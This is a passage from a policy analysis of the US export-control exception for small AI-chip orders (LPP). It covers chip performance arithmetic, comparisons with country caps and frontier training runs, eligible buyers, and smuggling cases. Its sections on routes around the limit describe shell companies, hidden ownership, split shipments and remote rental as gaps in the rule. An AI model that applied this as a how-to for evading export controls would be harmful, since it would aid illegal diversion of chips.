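The number of chips falls by about 90 percent from the top of the table to the bottom, but the total TPP stays at about 26,900,000. For the A100, H100, H200 and B200, a full allowance also gives the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, about 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second. A full allowance of newer chips would still have used less power. By the power ratings in Anthropic's comment, 5,388 A100s draw about 2.2 megawatts, while 672 chips in GB200 systems draw about 0.8 megawatts. It is also easier to connect 672 chips into one cluster than 5,388.

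The B300 is different because Nvidia increased its 4-bit speed without increasing its 16-bit speed. A chip's TPP is the highest value it reaches at any precision, so the B300's comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run finished models. A customer who used the whole limit on B300s and trained in 16-bit arithmetic would have had about a third less computing power than one who chose B200s.

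Exporters used to halving the H100's headline figure could have miscalculated the B300's TPP, because the B300's dense 4-bit speed is about three quarters of its sparse speed, not half. An exporter who halved the sparse figure would have calculated 36,000 TPP per chip and concluded that nearly 750 chips fit within the limit, about 50% more than the actual number.

The H100 and H200 have the same TPP because they contain the same processor. The Institute for Progress describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. It has six memory stacks, of a more advanced type than the H100's five. This makes it better at running trained models, so a customer who planned to do that could get more out of the same allowance by choosing the H200.

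Most customers bought whole servers or racks, which left part of the annual limit unused. The limit allowed 212 eight-chip H100 servers (1,696 chips), nine 72-chip GB200 racks, or six GB300 racks. One GB200 rack comes to 2,880,000 TPP, just below the advance-notice threshold, while one GB300 rack comes to about 4,320,000 TPP and would have required a notice.

### Comparison with the country cap

One customer's annual limit was about 3.4 percent of the 790,000,000 TPP per-country cap on what BIS would license to most Tier 2 countries from 2025 through 2027. Ten customers in one country, each using the full limit in all three years, could have received 807,000,000 TPP, or about 51,000 H100s. That is more than the cap, and the country would still have had its whole cap available for licensed orders. Anthropic put the price of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, so the ten customers would have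 spent about $1.2 billion.

BIS did not limit how many customers in a country could use LPP, so the exception's total effect on a country depended on how many separate organizations there could afford the chips. Most Tier 2 countries probably had few such organizations in 2025, but a large economy such as India could plausibly have had more than ten.

LPP orders fell outside the cap because of how BIS measured it. BIS described the cap as a limit on the computing power installed in a country, but it calculated how much of the cap a country had used by adding up the TPP *licensed* for that country since the start of 2025. LPP orders had no license, so they added nothing to the total. BIS's question-and-answer page was less careful, saying that "exports and reexports of advanced ICs" would count toward the caps, which seemed to include LPP orders, but its press release expressly excluded them.

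BIS's published figure for a country would thus have understated the computing power there. A country could have had 50,000 H100s under license and another 50,000 under LPP, and BIS would have shown it as at its cap.

Old chips also counted differently toward the two totals. Licensed chips stopped counting toward the cap when they failed or left the country. The annual limit applied to deliveries, so a customer that scrapped 100 chips in August did not get that part of its allowance back. But each customer's count returned to zero in January, while the cap had to last for three years.

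The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, argued that wafers and unpackaged chips could count against the cap several times as they moved between countries during manufacturing. It said a separate BIS rule of 16 January 2025 on chip foundries made this worse, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The annual limit largely avoided the problem because it counted only chips that went directly to their final owner.

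### Comparison with frontier training

Considering a 90-day training run, a plausible length, tests BIS's claim that the quantities were "well below" frontier needs more concretely. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, 1,700 H100s perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, or about 5 percent of the rule's 10^26 threshold for model weights. In a year they perform about 2 × 10^25, or about 20 percent of the threshold.

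Perkins Coie's comparison of that threshold with existing models implies that the largest training runs as of January 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. One customer's annual allowance of chips could perform about a tenth of that number in 90 days. BIS's description was accurate when it issued the rule.

The gap has probably widened a great deal since then. Developers publish little about the size of their largest training runs, but BIS's forecast gives some idea. The allocations for national validated end users ran about twelve months behind that forecast, so the 2027 allocation of about 320,000 H100s should correspond to the frontier cluster BIS expected in 2026. Such a cluster would perform about 10^27 operations in 90 days at 40 percent of peak.

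A projection from past growth gives a similar number. Anthropic cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that US developers were increasing their training computation about fivefold each year. At that rate, 5 × 10^25 operations in January 2025 becomes roughly 10^27 by the end of 2026. If these forecasts are about right, a 90-day run on one customer's allowance would use half a percent of the computation of a 2026 frontier run.

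But a developer could train a very capable model on a cluster smaller than those used for frontier models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and that it performed comparably to leading closed models. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China until the 2023 controls, had slower connections between chips but the same TPP. DeepSeek's cluster therefore totaled about 32,400,000 TPP, only 20 percent more than one customer's annual limit.

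DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the full training of V3, which would take 68 days on 1,699 H100s. The main training run took about 3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token (a short piece of text). The same number of H100s could do that many operations within 90 days. So a single customer could have received enough chips in one year, without a license, to repeat V3's training, one of the most notable runs of 2024.

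This comparison somewhat overstates what the small cluster could do. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training, not the experiments that came before it. The company also had chips outside this cluster, including 10,000 A100s that, according to Anthropic's comment, it acquired before the controls applied to them. Those A100s total about 50,000,000 TPP, nearly twice the annual limit. A customer with only 1,700 H100s would have had to run its experiments on the same chips, and would also have needed DeepSeek's skill.

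The 16-bit calculation also leaves out the speedup from lower-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast as 16-bit. If a developer could use 8-bit arithmetic throughout and still reach 40 percent of peak, 1,700 H100s would perform about 10^25 operations in 90 days and 4 × 10^25 in a year. The yearly total is close to that of a frontier training run in January 2025, although no developer would want to spend a year on one run.

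A single customer could also have accumulated about 5,100 H100s by using the full limit in 2025, 2026 and 2027. In 16-bit arithmetic, these chips could train a model with 10^26 operations in about 19 months. That model would still have been far behind the frontier by then, if the forecasts above are right. But BIS had set the 10^26 threshold because US government experts expected models trained with that much compute to make serious misuse significantly easier, and that concern did not depend on how far ahead other developers were.

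Most organizations with 1,700 H100s would probably not have trained a large model from scratch. They could instead have fine-tuned a model whose weights were already public, which means training it further for their own purposes. BIS chose not to control the resulting weights if the extra training was a "relatively small amount", which it defined as up to 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the original training, whichever was greater. In a year, 1,700 H100s perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. A full annual allowance was therefore very large for fine-tuning, though small for frontier training.

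The limit was also large for running trained models. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each active parameter, or about 7.4 × 10^10 operations for DeepSeek-V3. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, 1,700 H100s could produce about two million tokens per second, enough for a chatbot or a surveillance system with very many users. BIS set the limit by reference to training and did not publish a similar estimate of what a customer could do by running a trained model on the chips.

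## Which universities, hospitals and companies it covered

In the fact sheet announcing the diffusion rule, the White House said the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were small enough for the exception. It singled out orders from universities, medical institutions and research organizations, and called their purposes "clearly innocuous".

The White House published no figures to support this. It also spoke only of orders, and small orders can make up most of the orders but few of the chips. If 95 customers order 64 H100s each and five customers order 20,000 each, 95 percent of the orders are small, but they contain only about 6 percent of the chips. Actual purchases were also uneven. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought about 485,000 chips of the H100's generation in 2024, many of them for data centers in the United States. LPP would have allowed about 285 customers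 combined to receive that many chips in a year.

It is also unclear which orders the White House meant. Buyers in Tier 1 rarely had a reason to use LPP, so if the White House included their orders, its claim is weak evidence of how many customers the exception would have helped. A large company can also place many orders of fewer than 1,700 chips each, but LPP's annual limit would have applied to the total.

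BIS did not publish the missing data either. The rule's docket (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) lists 67 public comments and no supporting documents. BIS also did not prepare a regulatory flexibility analysis, which estimates a rule's effects on small businesses and other small organizations in the United States. The law requires this analysis only when an agency must propose a rule before issuing it, and export controls are exempt from that step.

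The closest thing to a forecast is in the rule's paperwork section, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the whole rule would add 800 submissions. It did not break this number down by license applications, license exceptions and export declarations. Every export under LPP required the exporter to email a statement, so if 800 is an annual figure, as such estimates usually are, BIS expected at most several hundred LPP shipments a year. BIS may have estimated too low, since it said that exporters rarely have to submit anything for a license exception, which is true of most exceptions but not of LPP.

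Outsiders could not easily have checked the claim. AI chip exports to most countries had needed no license before 2025, so BIS had no license applications from which to count those countries' orders. It did have applications for other countries, but when a commenter on the 2022 chip controls asked for fuller licensing statistics, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replied that a statute generally required it to withhold such information unless release was in the national interest.

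The White House was probably right about orders, since few organizations of any kind could afford 1,700 H100s in a year. There is no good basis for estimating the share of chips.

### The same terms for every kind of buyer

Under section 740.29, eligibility for LPP depended on where the customer was, where its parent company had its headquarters, and whether Part 744 prohibited the use or the user. Universities, hospitals, chatbot start-ups, cloud companies, hedge funds and police forces all qualified on the same terms.

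The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the preamble that the exception would help transactions "not intended to contribute to the development of advanced AI models". But exporters had to ask what a customer intended only to rule out the uses that Part 744 prohibited, so a start-up that openly planned to train the best model it could on 1,600 H100s was eligible.

BIS could have limited LPP to accredited universities and licensed hospitals, since it restricted who could use another exception in the same rule and for what purpose. ACM was open only to private companies and individuals, and only for developing, producing or storing chips.

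There were good reasons not to base eligibility on the type of buyer. An exporter can calculate an order's total processing performance (TPP) from a datasheet, but it would have trouble judging whether a private institute in another country is a genuine research organization. A buyer can also change what it does with its chips after they arrive. Academic status is a weak safeguard. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions had used it to justify imports of restricted chips.

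Because the same limit applied to every buyer, BIS could not set a higher one for the buyers it worried about least. A cancer institute that needed 2,000 H100s for medical imaging would have been over the limit, while a cloud company with 1,600 would have been under it and could have rented them to almost anyone.

The annual limit applied to the "ultimate parent entity", but BIS did not say who that was for a state university or a public hospital. If the state counted as the parent, all of a country's public universities and hospitals would have shared a single allowance of 1,699 H100s.

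That reading would have made the exception nearly useless to the institutions the White House emphasized, so BIS probably did not intend it. It is more natural to treat a university with its own legal personality and governing board as its own parent. The case for treating a hospital this way is weaker if a health ministry owns and runs it directly. An exporter selling to several such hospitals in one country would have been wise to ask BIS before applying a separate limit to each.

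### How each country's position changed

Before the rule, buyers in most Tier 2 countries could buy any number of chips without a license. The faster processing of small orders was therefore not an improvement for them, though the White House described it as one.

The October 2023 rule required a license for countries in Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes). The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted any country also in Group A:5 or A:6, two lists of partners. The table applies that test to several Tier 2 countries.

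| Country | Groups that mattered in October 2023 | License needed before January 2025? | Intended effect of LPP on a small order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India, Poland, Switzerland | A:5 | No | Softened a new requirement |
| Singapore | A:6 | No | Softened a new requirement |
| Israel | D:4, but also A:6 | No | Softened a new requirement |
| Brazil | None of these | No | Softened a new requirement |
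| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | D:4 | Yes | Removed an existing requirement |
| Vietnam | D:1 | Yes | Removed an existing requirement |

The "no" entries are for cases where the buyer did not belong to a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country and no other restriction applied.

In 2024, a Polish university could have ordered 100 H100s without tracking an annual limit or signing a statement for BIS. Under the diffusion rule, it would have had to sign a statement, buy directly instead of through a distributor, and get permission before passing the chips to another Polish university. This was still much less trouble than getting a license.

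The change also affected some companies from Tier 2 countries when they bought chips in Tier 1. Before 2025, a Swiss drug company could equip a laboratory in Germany without a license, because under the October 2023 rule a buyer's headquarters mattered only if it was in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Under the diffusion rule, the same laboratory had to use LPP or another authorization.

LPP was meant to let suppliers fill small orders from buyers such as a hospital in Abu Dhabi or a start-up in Hanoi without a license. Suppliers had previously needed one for every order. Since October 2023, BIS had presumed that it would approve such applications, but suppliers still had to apply and wait. The wait could be long. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that US officials had slowed approvals of large AI-chip shipments to the Middle East.

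The drafting problem in section 740.2 undermined that gain. Read literally, the section ruled out LPP for countries that had already needed licenses before the rule, so LPP only eased the new license requirement. BIS had still not corrected the wording by July 2026, according to *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulation.

Large buyers in the Gulf and Vietnam would have faced tighter limits even if LPP had worked as BIS described. Before 2025, BIS presumed approval of their license applications with no fixed national ceiling, but after January 2025 it did so only up to the country cap. A cloud company in Riyadh buying 50,000 chips stood to lose from the rule unless it became a validated end user, although a bank there buying 50 stood to gain.

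The new burden on countries such as India and Poland never took effect because BIS decided, two days before exporters had to comply, not to enforce the rule.

### Real systems measured against the limit

A hospital that bought one server with eight H100s would have used about half a percent of its annual limit. The limit began to matter only for larger systems in Tier 2 countries. Their owners ordered or planned most of them before the diffusion rule, so this section compares them with what LPP would have allowed in one year.

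| System or buyer | Location | Chips | Approximate TPP | Share of one annual limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freyja, biomedical research | Iceland | 248 H100s | 3,900,000 | 15% |
| Helios, university computing center | Poland | 440 GH200s | 7,000,000 | 26% |
| Shaheen III, university supercomputer | Saudi Arabia | About 2,800 GH200s | 44,000,000 | 165% |
| Alps, national research machine | Switzerland | About 10,000 GH200s | 158,000,000 | 590% |
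| Yotta, commercial cloud (planned) | India | 16,384 H100s | 259,000,000 | 960% |

The GH200 combines a processor of the H100's design with a general-purpose CPU, so it counts as about the same TPP as an H100.

Freyja belongs to Amgen, a US drug company, which announced in January 2024 that it would install the system at its genetics subsidiary deCODE in Reykjavik. LPP would have covered it, but AIA would not have, because Iceland is in Tier 2. A single shipment of all 248 chips would have been just large enough to require advance notice. The chips would have counted against Amgen's worldwide limit, along with any others it bought under LPP for sites in other countries.

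Amgen would have been better placed than an Icelandic hospital to get a license for several thousand chips in Iceland. The Bureau of Industry and Security presumed approval of license applications for companies headquartered in Tier 1, regardless of room under a country cap, while an Icelandic hospital's application had to fit within Iceland's cap.

Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Grace Hopper powers AI supercomputers* lists both Helios and Alps as Grace Hopper machines. Cyfronet, the computing center of AGH University in Krakow, runs Helios. The 440 chips in Helios would have left the university with room for about 1,250 more that year, if the university counted as its own parent.

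A system of that size is useful for more than small academic projects. The developers of Bielik, a Polish language model, used 256 of Helios's chips to train an 11-billion-parameter version from an existing open model, which takes far less computation than training a new one. A university with a few hundred chips could therefore adapt a model to a national language and use only a fraction of its limit.

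King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, in Saudi Arabia, is the only university in the table whose plans exceeded LPP's annual limit. It planned about 2,800 GH200s for Shaheen III, roughly 1,100 over the limit. If LPP applied to Saudi Arabia at all, the university could have received 1,699 chips in December and the rest in January. Otherwise it would have needed a license for at least part of the system, and the licensed chips would have used as much as 6 percent of the country's cap.

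The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, part of the public university ETH Zurich, would have needed six years to assemble its Alps supercomputer under LPP. It could have sought a license, but that would have used a fifth of Switzerland's cap for 2025 through 2027. It could also have applied to become a national validated end user, whose allocation in early 2025 was about four times the size of Alps.

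A smaller machine could still have been useful to Swiss researchers. In 2025, they released Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on up to 4,096 of Alps's chips. They reported using about 6.7 × 10^24 operations. An annual allowance of 1,699 H100s, running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, could do the same computation in just under four months. That would have been enough for Apertus if the researchers could wait and nobody else needed the machine.

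A regional cloud provider could quickly outgrow the exception. In 2023, Yotta, a data-center company in Mumbai, announced plans for 16,384 H100s, which would have used about a third of India's cap if bought under license. Yotta would have been better off as a national validated end user, because its purchases would not have counted toward the cap.

Start-ups often rent computing power instead of buying chips. In 2025, the Indian government selected Sarvam AI to build a national language model and arranged for it to use 4,096 H100s for six months. LPP normally counted chips against their owner, so a start-up that rented computing power would usually have had no LPP total of its own. The start-up depended on whether its cloud provider could get enough chips.

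These systems suggest that the limit was generous for a hospital, a university department or a young company, and for most whole universities in 2025. It was much too small for a national supercomputer or a large cloud business. The White House seems to have expected some ordinary users to exceed the limit, since it said the country cap would make US technology available to foreign governments, healthcare providers and other local businesses.

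### Objections about access and cost

Companies objected to the diffusion rule mainly because of the country caps and the worldwide license requirement. Nvidia complained in January 2025 that the rule would control technology already common in gaming computers. The Semiconductor Industry Association criticized the Biden administration for rushing out such a large change just before a presidential transition, without meaningful input from industry. Some of these criticisms also apply to small buyers, although they were not specifically about LPP.

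BIS had a reasonable answer to Nvidia's example, because a hospital could buy a few powerful workstations under License Exception ACA without using any of its LPP limit.

#### Buying through resellers

Excluding distributors was a more serious obstacle for the buyers the White House had emphasized. A public hospital may have to hold a tender in the local language and currency, and to buy from a company that can repair the equipment. Nvidia and the large server manufacturers may not want to handle an order for two servers themselves.

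Such a buyer could try to arrange a direct sale, like the Brazilian university in the earlier example. If that was impossible, the reseller or exporter could apply for a license, and BIS would presume approval as long as the country had room under its cap. This could work for a hospital that could wait, but the hospital would lose both advantages of LPP, since it would depend on a government decision and its few chips would count toward the cap.

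#### The cost of compliance

An exporter has to make the same checks whether it is selling eight chips or 1,600. The cost of those checks would be trivial for a cloud company's order, but it might make a seller lose interest in an order for a single server.

Commenters had raised this problem about the October 2022 chip controls. One told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the rule was so complex that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that smaller companies would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply" by refusing legitimate sales. BIS disagreed that so few people could understand the controls, but it simplified parts of them and added guidance to help exporters recognize suspicious transactions.

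Over-compliance was at least as likely under LPP, because some of its terms were unclear and the exporter had no official approval to rely on. A cautious manufacturer might have refused to sell to a small university in Kazakhstan rather than pay a lawyer to work out whether section 740.2 allowed the sale. BIS could reasonably point out that the customer had little to do beyond signing a short statement, but that would not have helped a customer whose supplier refused to sell.

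#### Growth beyond the limit

In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that customers in Tier 2 countries were worried about getting enough American AI technology to support their economic growth. A company that started with 500 H100s under LPP had reason to share that worry, since it might need 5,000 two years later.

For moderate growth, BIS offered a license with a presumption of approval. This was a practical option because an order for 5,000 H100s would have used only about a tenth of a country's cap.

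Everyone in the country drew on the same cap, so a university that outgrew LPP in 2027 might have found that cloud companies had already used it up. BIS's policy was then to deny the university's application. The university could have seen on BIS's web page that the cap was running out, but it could not reserve a share without a firm order.

An organization that wanted 2,500 chips could still rent computing power, spread its purchases over several calendar years under LPP, or become a national validated end user, though the last option made little sense for an order of that size.

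#### National research programs

Governments plan further ahead than most companies and often decide on a supercomputer years before it arrives. BIS had set the country caps only through 2027, so a government planning a machine for 2029 could not know how many chips it would be able to import. BIS said the three-year figures would give predictability and that it would review allocations for later years annually.

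The European Commission objected in January 2025 that the rule restricted access for some EU member states but not others. Ten members were in Tier 1 and 17 were in Tier 2. The split was awkward because EU members buy research computers together. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that funds and owns many of these computers, is headquartered in Luxembourg, which was in Tier 2.

JUPITER, its machine in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200s. A similar purchase would have been about 14 times too large for LPP. It apparently would not have qualified for AIA either, because the owner was based outside Tier 1, even though Germany was in Tier 1. BIS presumed approval of licenses for Tier 1 destinations, so the purchase would probably have gone ahead, but the owner would first have had to apply for a license that a purely German owner would not have needed.

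In January 2025, India's government said that private companies had offered to supply about 18,700 AI chips, including nearly 13,000 H100s, for subsidized rental to researchers and start-ups. If the companies had needed to import all of those H100s under the new rule, each could have brought in up to 1,699 a year under LPP. Licensing all of them instead would have used about a quarter of India's cap.

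India could have sought a larger cap by giving the United States assurances. The White House said that such agreements would align a country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with US policies. When the Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule, the list of countries that had given assurances was empty. A government could expect a larger cap only after negotiations, and it did not yet know how long they would take or what the terms would be. In the meantime, its universities could have bought a few hundred chips under LPP.

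## Whether small orders could be combined or diverted

LPP limited how much each customer could receive but not how many customers could use it. A buyer that wanted more than its annual limit might therefore have tried to order through other companies or get chips from customers that had already received them.

If many separate organizations in one country each bought a full allowance, the country could lawfully accumulate more computing power than BIS would have licensed. Diversion to China, by contrast, is illegal in any quantity. It could also do harm at a smaller scale. Accumulated chips matter for frontier training only if someone can use thousands of them together, but a smuggler can sell a few servers at a time, and BIS believed that even small numbers of chips could help the Chinese military.

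### Routes around the limit

The text of the exception, BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), ruled out the two simplest ways to exceed the limit by combining small orders. Purchases from different sellers counted toward the same limit, and so did purchases by different subsidiaries of one parent.

Both rules depended on the customer's honesty, since no seller could see what the others had delivered. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), raised the question of whether exporters had any duty beyond collecting the customer's certification. They did, because BIS holds exporters responsible for warning signs they ignore. But they had only a weak incentive to look hard for such signs. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become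 a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), point out that an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but is reportedly reluctant to do so.

#### Companies with different owners

The largest gap was that Section 740.29 tested only ownership, so two companies with unrelated owners each had their own limit even if they shared a manager, a lender, a data center and a customer. LPP had no equivalent to the rule in US securities law that counts investors as a single holder if they agree to act together when they buy shares in a listed company.

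The section also does not say whether the "ultimate parent entity" can be a person. If one person owned several companies without a holding company, each company might have argued that it was its own ultimate parent. BIS would probably have rejected that argument, but the wording does not rule it out.

An owner could also have concealed a stake by having associates hold the shares in their own names. This would have broken the rule, but the paperwork would have looked the same as an honest company's.

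Chips could also end up under one company's control without anyone making a false statement. A Tier 1 owner could count its chips against the limit of the company that operated them, but it did not have to. Ten owners could each use their own limit and hire the same operator, which would run almost 17,000 H100s without using its own limit.

#### Smaller shipments

Every shipment counted toward a customer's annual limit, so splitting an order into shipments below the advance-notice threshold did not increase what the customer could receive. But BIS might not learn of a split shipment until 30 days after export. By then, officials could no longer stop the chips at the port, though they could still investigate the buyer and block its later orders.

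#### Resale

Resale within a country needed separate authorization because LPP excluded in-country transfers. Resale across a border was a reexport, which LPP did cover. A company in Malaysia could therefore apparently have sold its chips to one in Indonesia under LPP, if it obtained the buyer's statement and sent BIS a copy. The chips would then have counted toward the Indonesian company's limit, and the Malaysian company would not have recovered its own allowance. (BIS's exclusion of distributors would presumably have prevented anyone from doing this as a regular business.)

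A customer that resold its chips to China would have broken the law, but BIS had no routine way to find out. After the exporter sent in the statement, nobody had to report where the chips were. CSIS noted that exporters generally cannot see whether a customer passes its chips on, and gave the example of a buyer that uses up its limit and then gets more chips through another company.

#### Remote rental

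A customer could also keep its chips and rent them out over the internet. LPP controlled the movement of hardware, and someone who logged in from Shanghai would not receive any.

The customer had promised not to transfer the chips "to any use or user prohibited under Part 744". The regulations treat a change of end use within a country as a transfer, so a customer would plausibly have broken that promise by letting a Chinese military-intelligence agency use its chips. Renting them to an ordinary Chinese AI company for a purpose that Part 744 did not prohibit would not have broken it. One annual allowance was enough to repeat the final training of DeepSeek-V3 in about ten weeks, so a Chinese developer could have rented a useful amount of computing power from a single LPP customer.

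The largest Chinese companies would have needed much more. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025), another CSIS analysis, reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, that is enough for about 450,000 chips, or more than 260 annual allowances. LPP would have been a poor way to supply a customer of that size, even if smaller ones could have used it.

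### Thirty buyers at the limit

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule and 30 companies in one Tier 2 country had each received 1,699 H100s in the same calendar year. Suppose also that no two of them had named the same parent company.

Together the companies would have 50,970 chips after one year, with about 2 percent more computing power than the country could receive under license in three years. None of it would count toward the country cap. If someone connected all the chips in one cluster and ran them at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, they would perform 10^26 operations in about two months, while one company's chips would take more than four years.

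If each order went in a single shipment, BIS would receive 30 advance notices and 30 signed statements. If each company split its order into shipments of at most 200 chips, it would need nine shipments, and BIS would receive 270 signed statements but no advance notices.

At least on a literal reading, it would receive no notice that a customer had reached its limit, because 1,699 H100s total just under 26,900,000 TPP.

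The statements would not have helped BIS add up the purchases either, because the required wording did not include the number of chips or their TPP. Export declarations would have given quantities only for servers leaving the United States.

BIS could have received exactly the same papers in several different situations:

- The buyers are separate banks, universities and cloud companies that use their own chips. Every order is lawful.
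- The buyers have separate owners but have agreed to rent all their capacity to one AI developer. Section 740.29 does not appear to prohibit this, provided that the developer and its work are not subject to Part 744.
- One person or company secretly owns all 30. If they share one limit, at least 49,271 of the chips have no authorization.
- The secret owner is a company headquartered in China. None of the orders qualified.

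To tell these apart, BIS would have needed to know who controlled each company and where it got the money. Public company registers often list only the direct shareholders, who may be holding the shares for someone else. The money might be more revealing, because a full allowance cost about $40 million, and an order that large from a new company with no revenue ought to worry any exporter.

BIS would also have had to check that the chips had arrived and stayed. Each company would need around 2.4 megawatts of electricity, and all 30 together would need about 70. An official who visited could easily identify a buyer with no suitable building or power supply, but would first have had to ask for the installation address because the statement did not include it.

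The example is extreme. Thirty organizations with $40 million each to spend on chips would have been unusual in most Tier 2 countries, and 270 statements would have been a noticeable share of the 800 submissions BIS expected under the whole rule. A smaller scheme would have attracted less attention. Three companies with one hidden owner could have obtained about 5,100 H100s in a year, and BIS would have had little reason to compare their paperwork.

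### Evidence from smuggling cases

No public evidence shows that anyone abused LPP. As Morrison Foerster reported, BIS told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on 15 May 2025, so sellers to most countries never had to rely on the exception. The evidence does show how smugglers obtained chips under other rules, and how much demand there was for the chips in China.

#### The Super Micro case

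The Department of Justice's 2026 press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the largest alleged scheme. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of a US server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, identifies the manufacturer as Super Micro.

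According to the indictment, the three directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They and the company's executives allegedly prepared false records that presented the company as the end user, and sent many of the servers on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The defendants are presumed innocent.

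A single customer could not have bought nearly that much under LPP. The $510 million equals almost 13 annual allowances at Anthropic's figure of $40 million each. To spend $2.5 billion over two years, the alleged conspirators would have needed about 31 companies that each bought a full allowance in both years. Epoch AI estimates the computing power involved at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would have required more than 40 such companies.

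The annual limit would thus have been a real obstacle to this scheme, or would have forced the buyer to apply for a license. The case raises more concern about LPP's reliance on exporters. Under LPP, the manufacturer would have collected the customer's statement and checked who owned the customer, but two of the accused worked for the manufacturer and allegedly deceived its compliance staff.

In a separate case, the Department of Justice alleged that a Chinese national and two US citizens took part in a conspiracy, beginning in 2023, that falsely named companies in Thailand as the buyers of servers bound for China. This case is closer to the shell-company problem because the names on the orders allegedly concealed where the servers were going.

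#### Purchases by Chinese universities

*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, documents much smaller quantities. It examined Chinese procurement contracts dated from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted US-designed chips for about $1.7 million. Regional resellers often handled the sales, and the chips were frequently part of large orders for many kinds of equipment, which made them harder for US regulators to notice.

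Even if all 56 were H100s, they would amount to about 3 percent of one annual allowance, so a single dishonest LPP customer could have supplied all of them and still had more than 1,600 chips left. The study is therefore good evidence of demand for small quantities, including from institutions with defense ties. It is much weaker evidence of total demand, because the contracts cover only some buyers over six and a half months.

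The contracts also do not show how the chips entered China. The public documents in which Reuters found other purchases do not show this either, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* (2026). The Harbin Institute of Technology bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, and Beihang University bought a workstation with four in March 2026. The A100 dates from 2020, and BIS did not restrict it until October 2022, so some of these chips could have entered China legally before then.

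#### Estimates of the total

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They had no count of smuggled chips, so they built a statistical model from reported cases and ran it many times with different assumptions.

They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. They described the data on sellers' claimed stock, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, as patchy and probably unreliable.

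The model has two smuggling routes, according to CNAS's note on the method. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them to China. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies, buy large volumes directly from server makers and divert some of the chips. *AI chip smuggling into China*, an earlier report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also includes a scenario in which many shell companies buy small quantities from distributors.

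The shell-company route resembles the feared abuse of LPP, except that LPP required direct sales, and BIS said that it was unavailable for sales through distributors. Each shell company would therefore have had to persuade a manufacturer or another exporter to deal with it directly. This may have been a greater obstacle for a smuggler than the annual limit, since registering 30 companies is much easier than making them all look like plausible customers.

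Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median estimate would be about a third of all AI computing power in China. Epoch AI combined two calculations. One started from reported diversions and adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to sell.

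The first calculation depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of 25 percent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The reported cases alone, most of which are allegations that no court has tested, came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents.

| Evidence | Source | Amount | Number of annual LPP allowances |
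| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Servers allegedly bought by the Southeast Asian company, 2024–2025 | Epoch AI | About 141,000 H100-equivalents | 83 |
| Restricted chips in Chinese procurement contracts | C4ADS | At least 56 chips | 0.03, if all were H100s |
| Chips smuggled in 2024, median estimate | Grunewald and Fist | About 140,000 chips, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents | About 60 |
| Computing power smuggled through 2025, median estimate | Epoch AI | 660,000 H100-equivalents | About 390 |

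The Super Micro case and the case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for almost 90 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of reported diversions. On this evidence, most known smuggling involved customers far too big to use LPP.

Small buyers may still matter more than the list suggests. Investigators are probably more likely to find a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers than one that buys a few racks, because larger purchases leave more traces. Journalists have reported many small sales inside China. One seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, according to Epoch AI. But traders could have split up large smuggled shipments, so small sales in China do not show that the chips left the legal market in small orders.

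### The argument over the threshold

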